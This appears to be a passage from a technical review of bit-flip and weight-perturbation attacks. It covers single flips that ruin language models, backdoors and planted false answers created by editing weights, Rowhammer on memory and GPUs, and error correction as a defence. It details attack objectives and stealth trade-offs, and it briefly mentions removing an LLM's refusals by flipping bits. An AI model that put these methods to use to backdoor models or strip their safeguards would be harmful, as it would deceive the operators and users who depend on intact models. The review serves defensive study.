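| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 38 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% | 52 | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% | 22 | none |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 40 | 2 |

The true numbers could be higher, since each search tested only 100 candidates. Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs, and they seem to have used the same questions to choose a flip and to measure its damage, which would favour the attack. But a fall from 77% to 0% is too large for selection to explain. The flips found with MMLU also worked on other tasks, cutting Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 95% to 0% at judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2) and from 62% to 0% on school mathematics problems.

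Quantizing to 8 bits helps a little if the attacker can reach only the 8-bit weights. Under that limit, one flip was enough to break the model in 11 of 14 cases across MMLU and the film reviews, and the other three took 3, 5 and 7 flips. When the attacker could also flip bits in the short lists of values that stay in 16-bit form, one flip was enough in all 14.

The number of bits that can each ruin a model when flipped has no clear relation to the model's size. But Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, found that larger models were more robust. After 5,000 flips, accuracy was 4.8% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 58.4% for one with 70 billion. The two findings are compatible if larger models are better at withstanding many scattered flips but not a single flip in a critical weight.

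Yan and colleagues studied GGUF, a single-file format that people often download compressed models in. They selected 15 bits in Qwen and DeepSeek models, five for each of three effects: factual errors, weaker reasoning and harmful answers. Accuracy averaged 5.2% after flips in the bits selected for harmful answers, compared with 57.3% after flips in 15 random bits. Flips in the file's header or metadata stopped the model from working at all. For flips in the weights, average accuracy ranged from 18% in feed-forward layers to 38% in the table that turns tokens into vectors.

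Yan and colleagues report that one flip reduced a model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. The averages in their comparison of chosen and random bits may not come from single flips, because they describe each group as undergoing "500-bit flip units". *SBFA* is stronger evidence that one flipped bit can break a model.

### Extreme values and ordinary ones

A flip that turns 0.02 into 7 × 10³⁶ is easy to catch because the operator can record the smallest and largest weight in each layer and reject anything outside that range. Such a value may also crash the program, which doesn't help an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. When Guo and colleagues ran progressive bit search on a 32-bit Qwen-1.8B without a range limit, it stopped with a numerical error after four flips, with accuracy on film reviews still at 73%. With the limit, the same search reduced accuracy to 1% after 13 flips.

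A range check can't catch a change from 0.5 to −0.5, or any other flip that *SBFA* permits. It is also nearly useless for 8-bit weights, because almost every value the format can hold lies within the layer's normal range.

An ordinary-looking weight can still cause an extreme activation. If a weight receives an input of 1,000, changing it from 0.5 to −0.5 changes the output by 1,000. By the chain rule, the slope for a weight is its input times the slope for its output, so weights with huge inputs also tend to have steep slopes and high impact scores. An operator could check each layer's outputs against a limit instead of checking the weights, but the limit would have to allow the super activations that occur in a healthy model.

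### Are the vulnerable bits in super weights?

The locations of Guo and colleagues' ruinous bits partly agree with those of known super weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the bits are in the down-projection of block 1, which is also where the super weights of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B are. Guo and colleagues didn't compare the two, and Yu and colleagues' original list of super weights doesn't cover Llama 3, so a match of exact positions remains untested.

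There are too many ruinous bits for all of them to be in super weights. The impact score allows one bit per weight, so the 52 bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct belong to 52 different weights, while no model on Yu and colleagues' list has more than six super weights. When Guo and colleagues repeated the search without the down-projection of block 1, they still found 18 single flips that cut accuracy to nearly zero, mostly in the down-projection of block 0. In Gemma3-12B, the ruinous bits cluster much deeper, in blocks 11 to 17.

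A super weight's huge input might explain much of this, because every other weight in the same column of the matrix receives it too. Enlarging one of those weights, even to a value that is normal for the layer, would create a second huge activation where the trained model has none. Many ruinous bits would then be in the same column as a super weight but not in the super weight itself. Comparing the coordinates of the ruinous bits with those of the super weights would test this for block 1, though the bits in other matrices might need a different explanation.

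Das and colleagues set the flipped weights to zero and fine-tuned the model, which restored most of its accuracy. This suggests that flipping a weight can do harm even when the model doesn't need the original value, because the harm may come mainly from the new value. However, the fine-tuning could have made up for the missing weights.

### Damage that accuracy doesn't measure

A ruined image classifier still has to pick one of its labels, so its accuracy falls to chance level. A language model can write anything, and Guo and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct, so a model that writes nonsense scores 0%. Other tests compare only the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, and a severely damaged model can keep most of its score on them. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the super weights of OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on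 ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, measured this mismatch one flip at a time. They ran five search methods on three language models, kept the top 64 bits from each search, and tested every bit alone, with the attacked matrix in 8-bit form. In each cell of the table, the number on the left counts the flips that removed at least half of the model's MMLU accuracy, and the number on the right counts those that raised its perplexity to 1,000 or more. (The fifth method found only two flips that halved accuracy.)

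| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionBreaker | 1 / 61 | 62 / 48 | 0 / 0 |
| Progressive bit search | 0 / 2 | 44 / 6 | 3 / 3 |
| Deep Neural Lesion | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Deep Neural Lesion, one run | 0 / 5 | 12 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

Perplexity and accuracy disagree in both directions. By perplexity, nearly all the AttentionBreaker flips wrecked Llama-2-7B, but only one halved its accuracy. Part of the reason is that the model answered only 47.1% of the questions correctly before any flip, so even falling to the 25% expected from guessing would have cut its accuracy by 47%, just short of half. For 60 of the 64 flips, the most likely next token was not A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. The scoring was apparently limited to those four letters, so a model that had practically stopped answering still got some credit.

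Wang and colleagues also counted how often a damaged model gives the same output to different questions. At least 14 of the progressive-bit-search flips made Llama-2-7B give one answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions, while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. On Mistral-7B, at least 31 flips removed half or more of the accuracy without making any one answer dominate. Monitoring only accuracy, or only repeated answers, could therefore miss some of the damage.

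The same flips also damage vision-language models, which answer questions about images and often reuse an existing language model for the text. Wang and colleagues flipped the same bit positions in nine such models without searching again. All 64 AttentionBreaker flips removed at least half of the accuracy in the three models built on Llama-2-7B, as did 62 or 63 of them in the three built on Mistral-7B. The image questions have open-ended answers, so guesses are almost never right, which probably explains why the Llama-2 flips look so much worse here than on MMLU. Training a language model to handle images evidently doesn't remove its weak points. Yu and colleagues similarly found that super weights kept their positions when developers trained a model to follow instructions.

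Gemma-2-2B was hard to damage, and only progressive bit search found bits that did it serious harm. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because its activations have less extreme outliers, but they haven't tested that explanation. The larger Gemma3-12B was also the hardest target for Guo and colleagues, who found no single flip that ruined the model when its weights were stored in 8-bit form, but found 22 when they were stored in bfloat16.

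## Can changed weights take over a network without visible damage?

If a model's accuracy drops to chance, its operator will soon notice and can reload the weights. An attacker may therefore prefer a network that keeps working except on chosen inputs. These may be a single input or every input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch of coloured pixels in the corner of a photograph. A network that reliably misbehaves when the trigger is present has a backdoor.

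The older way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data with examples that pair the trigger with a false label, which requires access to the training process. Changing the stored weights instead requires access to the machine or the model file, and an attacker can do it after the developer has checked the model for backdoors.

### The attacker's objective

In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) write such attacks as one optimization problem with a limit on the number of flips:

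minimize λ₁ · L₁(b′, q) + λ₂ · L₂(b′), where b′ differs from b in at most k bits

Here b is the list of stored bits that the attacker is willing to change, b′ is the same list after the attack, and q is the trigger, which the attacker can also adjust. L₁ measures how far the altered network is from giving the output the attacker wants on the attacked inputs. L₂ is the ordinary loss on a sample of clean inputs with their correct labels. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much clean accuracy the attacker will give up for a more reliable attack.

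Suppose, with invented numbers, that both multipliers are 1. The intact network gives the wanted label a probability of 0.02 on images with the trigger, and gives the correct label 0.9 on clean images. L₁ is then about 3.9 and L₂ about 0.1, for a total of 4.0. If a set of flips changes these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.89, the total falls to about 0.17. A network that gave the wanted label to every image would bring L₁ close to zero, but the attacker would reject it because L₂ would be very large.

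The cap k on flips matters because each flip takes time and can leave traces, such as unusual cache activity, that a monitor might detect. Real memory chips also restrict which bits an attacker can flip. Most studies therefore report the number of flips, the attack success rate, and the accuracy on clean inputs.

### Backdoors in the last layer

In *TBT* (short for Targeted Bit Trojan), Rakin, He and Fan (2019) planted a backdoor by changing only the last layer of an 8-bit classifier. This layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the outputs of the neurons before it. The attacker

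1. picks the neurons whose weights to the target label have the steepest slopes;
2. adjusts the pixels of a small patch, with the network fixed, until the patch makes those neurons output about 10, a deliberately large value;
3. retrains only the weights from those neurons to the target label, on clean images with correct labels and patched images with the target label;
4. compares the old and new weights bit by bit and flips the bits that differ.

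The intact ResNet-18 labelled 91.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The attack added a patch covering about a tenth of the image. After 84 of the network's 88 million bits were flipped, across 24 weights, the network gave the target label to 91.9% of patched images, but its accuracy on unpatched images fell to 82.3%. With 413 flips across 97 weights, it gave the target label to 93.2% of patched images, and its accuracy on unpatched images was 89.1%.

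Anyone with a test set could notice a loss of almost ten points. The damage also depended on the target label and the patch's position. For the hardest label, clean accuracy fell to 80.9% with the patch at the bottom right and to 87.9% with the patch at the top left. On SVHN, a collection of photographed street numbers, the attack lowered a VGG16's accuracy from 99.6% to 73.9%, and its success rate was only 73.8%.

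The flip count is high partly because the retraining in step 3 doesn't take the number of flips into account. Gradient descent changes a weight only to reduce the loss, and the new value tends to differ from the old one in about half of its eight bits. The 413 flips average 4.3 per weight.

### One chosen image

Sometimes the attacker cares about a single input, such as one piece of network traffic that an intrusion detector should let through. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, make a classifier mislabel one chosen image without altering the image. They change only the last-layer weights for two labels, the correct one and the one the attacker wants. ResNet-18 has 2 × 512 such weights, or 8,192 bits.

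Their version of L₁ is

L₁ = max(m − wanted score + δ, 0) + max(correct score − m + δ, 0)

where m is the highest score that the intact network gives to any label other than the correct one, and δ is a safety margin. Suppose the correct label scores 12, the runner-up 9 and the wanted label 4, with a margin of 1. Then L₁ = 6 + 4 = 10. It reaches zero when the wanted label scores at least 10 and the correct one at most 8, which puts the wanted label ahead of all the others.

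Gradient descent can't adjust a bit gradually, because a bit can only be 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues get round this by letting the bits take fractional values during the optimization. For two bits, the four permitted settings are the corners of a square, which are the only points of the square that also lie on the circle drawn through them. The same is true of a cube and a sphere in any number of dimensions. The attacker therefore alternates between lowering the loss and pulling the solution towards both the cube and the sphere, until every value is close to 0 or 1. This method chooses all the flips together, whereas progressive bit search chooses them one at a time.

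The attack succeeded on every chosen image against an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet, with an average of 7.37 bit flips. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.09 percentage points, too little for an ordinary test to reveal.

In the 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues optimized a trigger together with the bit flips. On the same kind of network, an average of 3.4 flips made the network assign the target label to 95.6% of triggered images, while clean accuracy fell by 0.05 points. This attack works on images the attacker has never seen, yet it needs fewer than half as many flips as the attack on one unaltered image, probably because the trigger also pushes the network's output toward the target label.

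### Searching every layer

The last layer is a convenient target, but other layers may contain better ones. In *ProFlip*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) give every weight in the network a fitness score:

fitness = size of the slope × distance to the largest value in use in that layer

The score is zero if raising the weight would not help the attack. It closely resembles the impact score that Guo and colleagues later used to break language models with one flip. The attacker works within the layer containing the highest score. In each round, the attacker takes the weight with the highest score, tries a grid of values across the permitted range, and keeps the value with the lowest sum of clean loss and attack loss. Only the bits that differ between the old and new values need flipping.

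On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a 94% success rate against an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 12 bit flips, far fewer than the 413 above. On ImageNet, it took 15 flips. Chen and colleagues describe the accuracy on clean images as comparable to the intact network's.

Part of the attack's success comes from the trigger. Chen and colleagues optimize it to push the intact network towards the target label before flipping any bits. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single pattern, added to many different images, fooled networks with unaltered weights. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the same trigger's success rate on the intact network, and a low flip count may partly mean that the attacker relied more on changing the input and less on changing the weights.

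### One flip

OneFlip, an attack described in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), flips one bit of one last-layer weight in a network with 32-bit floating-point weights. The attacker chooses the weight and the bit first, then computes a trigger to suit them, because a trigger chosen in advance might not activate the altered weight.

In their example, a weight of 0.75 connects a neuron to the target label. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the weight to 1.5. The neuron normally outputs 0.1, and the trigger raises its output to 10. The table shows how much the connection adds to the target label's score.

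| Input | Before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image (neuron outputs 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Image with trigger (neuron outputs 10) | 7.5 | 15 |

The flip adds 7.5 points to the target label's score on triggered images and less than a tenth of a point on clean ones. Flipping the top exponent bit would have turned 0.75 into about 2.5 × 10³⁸ and ruined the network. A backdoor needs a change large enough to decide the outcome when the neuron is very active but too small to matter otherwise. Li and colleagues reason that most networks have more weights than they need, so some can change without affecting clean images.

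They tested the attack on four image collections and several architectures, including a vision transformer. On average, it succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.06 points. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports nearly the same results for quantized networks, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy.

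| Attack | Network and data | Flips | Attack success | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan, 24 weights | 8-bit ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 91.9% | 9.6 |
| Targeted Bit Trojan, 97 weights | 8-bit ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 413 | 93.2% | 2.8 |
| Single chosen image (2021) | 8-bit ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7.37 | 100% | 0.09 |
| ProFlip | 8-bit ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 94% | "comparable" |
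| Trigger, joint optimization (2022) | 8-bit ResNet-18, ImageNet | 3.4 | 95.6% | 0.05 |
| OneFlip | several, 32-bit | 1 | 99.6% | 0.06 |

The attacks in the table were tested with different data and triggers, so small differences between their results mean little. But the best attacks barely reduced clean accuracy, and those that flipped fewer bits were no less stealthy.

A defense against attacks that destroy a network's accuracy doesn't necessarily protect it from a hidden takeover. Converting a network to one-bit weights can make it much harder to reduce to chance-level accuracy. But in *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the conversion made the Targeted Bit Trojan easier, cutting the flips needed for a similar success rate from 206 to 50. That drop is roughly what we would expect if the attack changed the same number of weights in both networks, since changing a one-bit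 weight takes one flip and changing an 8-bit weight took about four.

### Small changes to every weight

An attacker who can replace the model file does not need to keep the number of bit flips small. Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, took trained networks and trained them further on a mixture of clean and triggered examples. Their objective has the same two parts, except that L₂ compares the altered network's output on clean inputs with the original network's predictions. They limit the change in each weight to ε. After every gradient step, they reset any weight that has changed by more than ε to the nearest allowed value, so with ε = 0.005 a weight that started at 0.050 ends up between 0.045 and 0.055.

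The trigger was a 5-by-5-pixel black square in the lower right corner of the image, and the target label was "dog". The table gives the results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the Euclidean length of the weight change as a share of the length of the original weights.

| Limit on each weight's change | Clean accuracy | Triggered images labelled "dog" | Relative length of change |
|---|---|---|---|
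| Intact network | 93.3% | about 10% | 0 |
| 0.002 | 89.3% | 75.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.005 | 92.0% | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | 92.2% | 99.99% | 9.5% |
| No limit | 92.9% | 99.99% | 13.0% |

A backdoored network therefore exists very close to the original, as measured by the largest change to any weight. At a limit of 0.005, that change was 0.22% of the network's largest weight. The two networks are less close by Euclidean distance. The tightest limit gave the worst results for both accuracy and backdoor success, and Garg and colleagues suspect that with so little room, the optimization favours the backdoor at the expense of accuracy. Deeper networks were easier to attack. At a limit of 0.002, the success rate was 18% for a ResNet with 20 layers, 37% with 32 and 75% with 56.

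The attack also worked on text. The trigger was the word "trigger" at the start of a film review, and the altered network was supposed to classify any such review as positive. With a limit of 0.01, one network did so 99% of the time, while its clean accuracy fell from 80.8% to 77.6%.

Garg and colleagues chose their triggers in advance, without fitting them to the network. This gives the attacker more control than OneFlip does. It also makes the result harder to attribute to the trigger rather than to the changed weights, because a black square has almost no effect on the intact network. However, their attacker has the original training data, which the bit-flip attacks don't require.

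### Keeping accuracy and destroying robustness

*Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* describes dense weight changes that make a network easy to fool on almost any input, unlike a backdoor, which responds to one trigger. Yu and colleagues started with a VGG19 that had been trained to resist adversarial images. They measured its ordinary accuracy and its adversarial accuracy, their term for accuracy on images whose pixels an attacker had shifted by up to 8 levels out of 255.

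Their search first trains the network to do badly on attacked images. It then minimizes the loss on clean images divided by the loss on attacked images, which restores ordinary accuracy while keeping the weakness. The attacker needs only 500 images and may change each weight by up to a fixed percentage of its size. The random changes in the table have the same limit.

| Largest change to each weight | Chosen change: accuracy / adversarial accuracy | Random change: accuracy / adversarial accuracy |
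|---|---|---|
| None | 80% / 45% | 80% / 45% |
| 2% | 78% / 38% | 80% / 39% |
| 6% | 76% / 22% | 79% / 36% |
| 10% | 77% / 8% | 78% / 34% |

At the 2% limit, the chosen weight change was hardly more effective than a random one. At 10%, it removed more than four-fifths of the network's robustness and lowered ordinary accuracy by three points. Yu and colleagues conclude that such weight settings are sparse around a trained network. Random changes at the 10% limit lowered adversarial accuracy by 11 points and ordinary accuracy by only two. The same amount of random change had less effect on a ResNet-56, lowering its adversarial accuracy from 48.5% to 45.5%.

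Yu and colleagues' proof that such settings exist consists of several theorems. The simplest concerns a network with one hidden layer that labels some image correctly. It assumes that

- near this image, the scores of any two labels differ by less than A;
- for any two labels, the weights from each hidden neuron to those labels differ by more than c;
- at least a share η of the hidden neurons output more than b on this image.

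Let γ be the limit on the change to each weight, ε the limit on the change to each pixel, and n the number of input values. If the number of hidden neurons is greater than

2A / (min(ε·γ·(n − 1), b) · c · η)

then some permitted change to the weights leaves the image correctly labelled but creates a misclassified image within ε of it. Tiny effects add up: changing each pixel by ε and each weight by γ shifts a neuron by up to about ε·γ per pixel, and with enough pixels and neurons the total exceeds the gap A between the scores.

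This example uses invented values of A = 10, c = 0.01, η = 0.5 and b = 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and a shift of 8 levels out of 255 is about 0.031. If each weight may change by 0.001, about 41,500 hidden neurons are sufficient under the theorem. That is far wider than most layers, but a narrower network may be just as vulnerable, since the theorem doesn't show that this width is necessary.

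A second theorem extends the result from one image to a whole distribution, assuming that the images lie in a space with fewer dimensions than the full pixel space. It guarantees a nearby network that is at least as accurate as the original but, for at least half of all images, misclassifies some input within ε of the image. Further theorems show that in deep networks with enough layers, some permitted change reduces a measure of robustness below any chosen level without lowering accuracy. That measure compares the gaps between scores with how fast the scores change with the input, so it only approximates how far an attacker must move an image.

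Yu and colleagues argue that most networks satisfy the conditions because trained weights behave much like random numbers. But the condition on c is harder to meet than this suggests, because it applies to the smallest of all the differences, and among random numbers the smallest difference shrinks as the layer gets wider. Adding neurons could therefore lower c about as fast as it helps the attacker. The theorems for deep networks have a similar weakness, because they require constants that don't get worse as layers are added. The experiments are better evidence that these settings exist in networks people use.

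### False answers from a language model

Attackers have more ways to go unnoticed with language models because the outputs are so varied. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues made three models give chosen false answers when asked who the first president of the United States was and which mountain is the highest in the world. For Qwen3-8B, the chosen answers were William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo.

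Their L₁ counts only the tokens of the false name, so the rest of the sentence is free to stay as it was. In each round they list the 100 bits with the highest impact scores and rank these again by

share of the attack loss removed − share of other performance lost

where other performance usually means accuracy on MMLU. Suppose one flip removes 60% of the attack loss and 40% of the MMLU accuracy, and another removes 40% and 1%. The first scores 0.20 and the second 0.39, so the attacker should take the second. (The paper describes choosing the lowest score, which appears to be a slip, since with this formula a higher score is better.)

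The search covered only the last layer, which turns the model's internal vector into a score for each token. With 8-bit weights, the attack succeeded on all three models.

| Model after the attack | Flips | Reading comprehension (DROP) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 56% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 76% | 81% | 48% |
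| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 62% | 65% | 52% |

Guo and colleagues describe the side effects as small, but their comparison has no scores for the intact models. In the same comparison, the three models, also in 8-bit form, scored 61%, 68% and 71% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, after another team's attack. The intact models would presumably score at least about as well. If so, the two planted falsehoods lowered each model's score by roughly 20 points or more, which is much more visible damage than the best attacks on image classifiers cause. One possible reason is that a weight in the last layer affects a token's score every time the model produces a word, whatever the question.

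The number of flips and the loss of accuracy also depend on what the attacker wants the model to write. Making the bfloat16 version of Qwen3-8B name Harrison, who was a president, took one flip. Making it name "Sakiko", a Japanese given name unrelated to the question, took eight. Planting two unrelated names together took 32 flips and lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems to 60%, while planting the two plausible names took four flips and lowered it to 81%. A false answer that is already somewhat likely under the model is apparently much closer in weight space than an arbitrary one.

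When Guo and colleagues allowed bit flips anywhere in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, not just in the last layer, four were enough to plant the false answers. However, the model then solved none of the mathematics problems, even though the ranking penalized damage to other tasks.

*SilentStriker* (2025) hides the damage differently, by keeping a model's language fluent while making its answers wrong in general. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, 50 flips left the 8-bit Qwen3-8B scoring between 3% and 9% on the three tests. Any benchmark would expose this, but a user who reads a few well-formed answers might not notice. In the two-part objective, the behaviour to preserve is now fluency rather than accuracy. Researchers have also used bit flips to remove a language model's refusals to answer harmful requests.

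### From nearby points to training

These attacks show that a network very close to a good one, by at least one measure of distance, can pass ordinary tests and still fail on inputs an attacker chose. The evidence is strong for image classifiers, since several teams found such networks using different methods, and the networks often lost less than a tenth of a percentage point of clean accuracy. The evidence is weaker for language models, where the one attack on chosen answers covers only two questions and seems to noticeably harm performance elsewhere.

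The attacks don't prove that training alone would produce such a network. Every search described here minimizes L₁, whereas ordinary training on clean data minimizes something close to L₂ alone. A backdoored network can have almost the same L₂ as a clean one, in which case the loss doesn't push training towards the backdoor and does little to push it away. The random changes that Yu and colleagues tried suggest that harmful settings are uncommon near a trained network, but a few random draws can't show how uncommon, and training doesn't move through weight space at random.

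Gradient descent easily finds these weights once the objective rewards them. Garg and colleagues used ordinary gradient steps and limited how far the weights could move. Training on poisoned data can achieve the same result without that limit, using the same kind of algorithm that produces good networks and changing only the examples. In a comparison by Rakin and colleagues, a VGG16 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images gave the target label to 99.8% of triggered images and classified 87.9% of clean ones correctly, compared with 91.4% for the clean network.

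## Can these attacks be carried out on real hardware, and what stops them?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers edited the weights in software and measured the result. An outside attacker needs a way to change the same bits in a running machine. Rowhammer is the most studied method because an ordinary program can attempt it without permission to write to the victim's memory.

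### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, holds each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells leak, so the memory recharges each row of cells regularly, typically every 64 milliseconds in ordinary DDR4 memory and every 32 milliseconds or less on graphics cards. Opening a row to read it disturbs the neighboring rows slightly. If a program opens one row often enough before the next recharge, the charge in a weak cell nearby can change enough to flip its bit. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, found that the weakest cell they tested on an RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation graphics card, flipped after about 12,300 openings.

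The attacking program reads only its own memory, so the rules that stop one program from writing to another's data don't prevent the attack. Memory makers have added circuits that detect rows that are read very often and recharge their neighbours early. But these circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly defeated them by reading more rows than they can track.

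*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) used Rowhammer to attack quantized networks on real computers. The attack searched for harmful bits only among those the memory could flip, and reduced 12 network designs to roughly chance-level accuracy within minutes.

### Why a bit chosen on paper may not flip

Abumandour and colleagues note that the positions of the weak cells, and the direction in which each one flips, depend on the individual memory device. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped the weak cells on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 memory modules. An operating system allocates memory in blocks called pages, which are 4 kilobytes each here. The share of pages with at least one flippable bit was 7.1% on the SK Hynix module, 36.7% on the Micron module and 60.9% on the Samsung module.

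An attacker who needs to flip one particular bit of a model from 0 to 1 must get the model's data placed in a memory page where the bit at that position can flip in that direction. By a rough calculation, the chance that at least one such page exists is about 25% on the SK Hynix module, which has 18,637 weak pages, and about 91% on the Samsung module, which has 159,719. This assumes that each weak page has exactly one flippable bit among its 32,768, at a random position and in a random direction.

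Flipping several chosen bits close together is much harder. The Targeted Bit Trojan described earlier flips 84 bits, all in weights that lead to a single label. Those weights take up 512 bytes, so the flips all fall within one page or two neighbouring ones, and a real page is unlikely to have weak cells in exactly those places. Roy and colleagues consider both that attack and ProFlip, which needs 12 flips, impossible to carry out on real memory.

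In real memory, weak pages often have more than one flippable bit. This improves the odds of finding a match, but hammering also flips bits that the attacker didn't choose. In a network with 32-bit floating-point weights, one unwanted flip in an exponent can ruin a model the attacker was trying to keep intact.

Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip, the single-flip backdoor attack, on all three modules. OneFlip's published results showed almost no loss of clean accuracy. The table gives the results for a 32-bit VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, which was 93.3% accurate before the attack.

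| Memory module | Pages with flippable bits | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

An operator would notice any of these drops in accuracy. OneFlip did better on the smaller ResNet-20. It worked well on the SK Hynix module, but clean accuracy still fell to 64.2% on the Samsung module. Roy and colleagues ran the rival attack themselves and hammered every target page for the same length of time, so gentler hammering might cause fewer unwanted flips.

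### Planning around the flips a chip allows

ROBBIN, Roy and colleagues' own attack, takes the unwanted flips into account when choosing memory pages. It starts with a map of every flip that a particular memory module can produce. For each page of the model, it ranks the weak memory pages by the total effect of their flips, estimated from the slope of the attack loss at each weight. It then tries the 20 best candidates on a copy of the model, applying all of a candidate's flips at once. A candidate has to raise the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy above a set minimum.

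Across the three modules, two networks and two number formats, the attack reached success rates close to 90% or higher on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%. On an 8-bit ResNet-20, it used 70 to 86 flips spread over 13 to 16 pages, and clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%, a far larger loss than the best theoretical attacks cause. The 8-bit VGG-16 lost only about two points.

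Much of the measured success comes from the trigger alone, without any bit flips. On the Micron module, Roy and colleagues repeated the test with the model kept out of every weak page, so that no weight changed. The trigger still fooled the 8-bit ResNet-20 on 62% of images and the 32-bit version on 49%. With the flips, the rates were 95% and 90%, so the changed weights added 33 and 41 percentage points.

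The attacker must know the model's weights, run a program on the victim's machine, map that machine's memory in advance and influence where the model's data is stored. Roy and colleagues consider this most realistic for a long-running service on a fixed machine, where one map can be reused for many attacks. *BridgeHammer* (2026) applies the same principle to computers whose main processor and built-in graphics processor share memory. It also builds the backdoor out of all the flips in the chosen memory pages.

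### From a few flips on a graphics card to control of the computer

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues hammered four of the several hundred memory banks on an RTX A6000 and found eight bits they could flip. They used four of those bits to attack five standard ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. On each of 50 tries, they shifted the model's position in memory at random to hit a different weight.

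Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. In the most damaging try with one of them, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08%. The other two hit mantissa bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The attacker did not need to search for critical weights. Within eight random tries, the average classifier had lost more than 99% of its accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that nearly half of all weights are vulnerable to a flip of that bit. With 32-bit weights, none of the available flips could hit the top exponent bit, and the attack did little damage.

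The experiment assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same card and the card's error correction is off. Nvidia replied in a July 2025 notice that switching on error correction mitigates the problem (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

Three attacks made public by early April 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, instead corrupt the graphics card's page tables, which record where each program's data is and what the program may access. A well-placed bit flip there lets the attacker read and write memory that belongs to others, including the computer's main memory. The computer's IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. According to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026), GDDRHammer works only if the IOMMU is off, as it is by default. *GPUBreach*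 (2026) reports taking control of the computer with the IOMMU on.

An attacker who can write anywhere in the card's memory can set any weight to any value, which removes most of the difficulty of choosing bits. They can also change a million weights as easily as one, so the dense perturbations described earlier become as practical as a single flip.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) greatly increased the number of flips by hammering harder. The table gives flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000 with error correction off.

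| Attack | Year | Flips per gigabyte | Demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | 16 | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge | 2026 | 18 | Control of the computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 2026 | 45 | Control of the computer, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 2026 | 758 | Control of the computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the computer, error correction on |

### What error correction stops

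Error-correcting code, or ECC, stores extra bits from which the memory can work out whether something has changed. On the RTX A6000, Lin and colleagues found that one extra byte protects each block of 16 bytes, which is enough for eight 16-bit weights. The outcome depends on how many bits flip in the same block:

- one flip: the memory repairs it and the program continues;
- two flips: the memory detects an error that it can't repair, and the card stops every program until a reset;
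- three flips: the memory can mistake the error for a single flip, "repair" the wrong bit and carry on with four wrong bits.

GPUThor produces enough flips for some blocks to receive two or three. With ECC off, four banks of the A6000 produced about 57,000 flips. With ECC on, the same number of banks produced 94 errors of the kind that stops the card and one silent error, which changed four bits in places the attacker couldn't freely choose. ECC therefore removed nearly all the flips that an attacker could have used to alter a weight unnoticed. Direct attacks that depend on particular bits, such as OneFlip, would have almost no usable flips.

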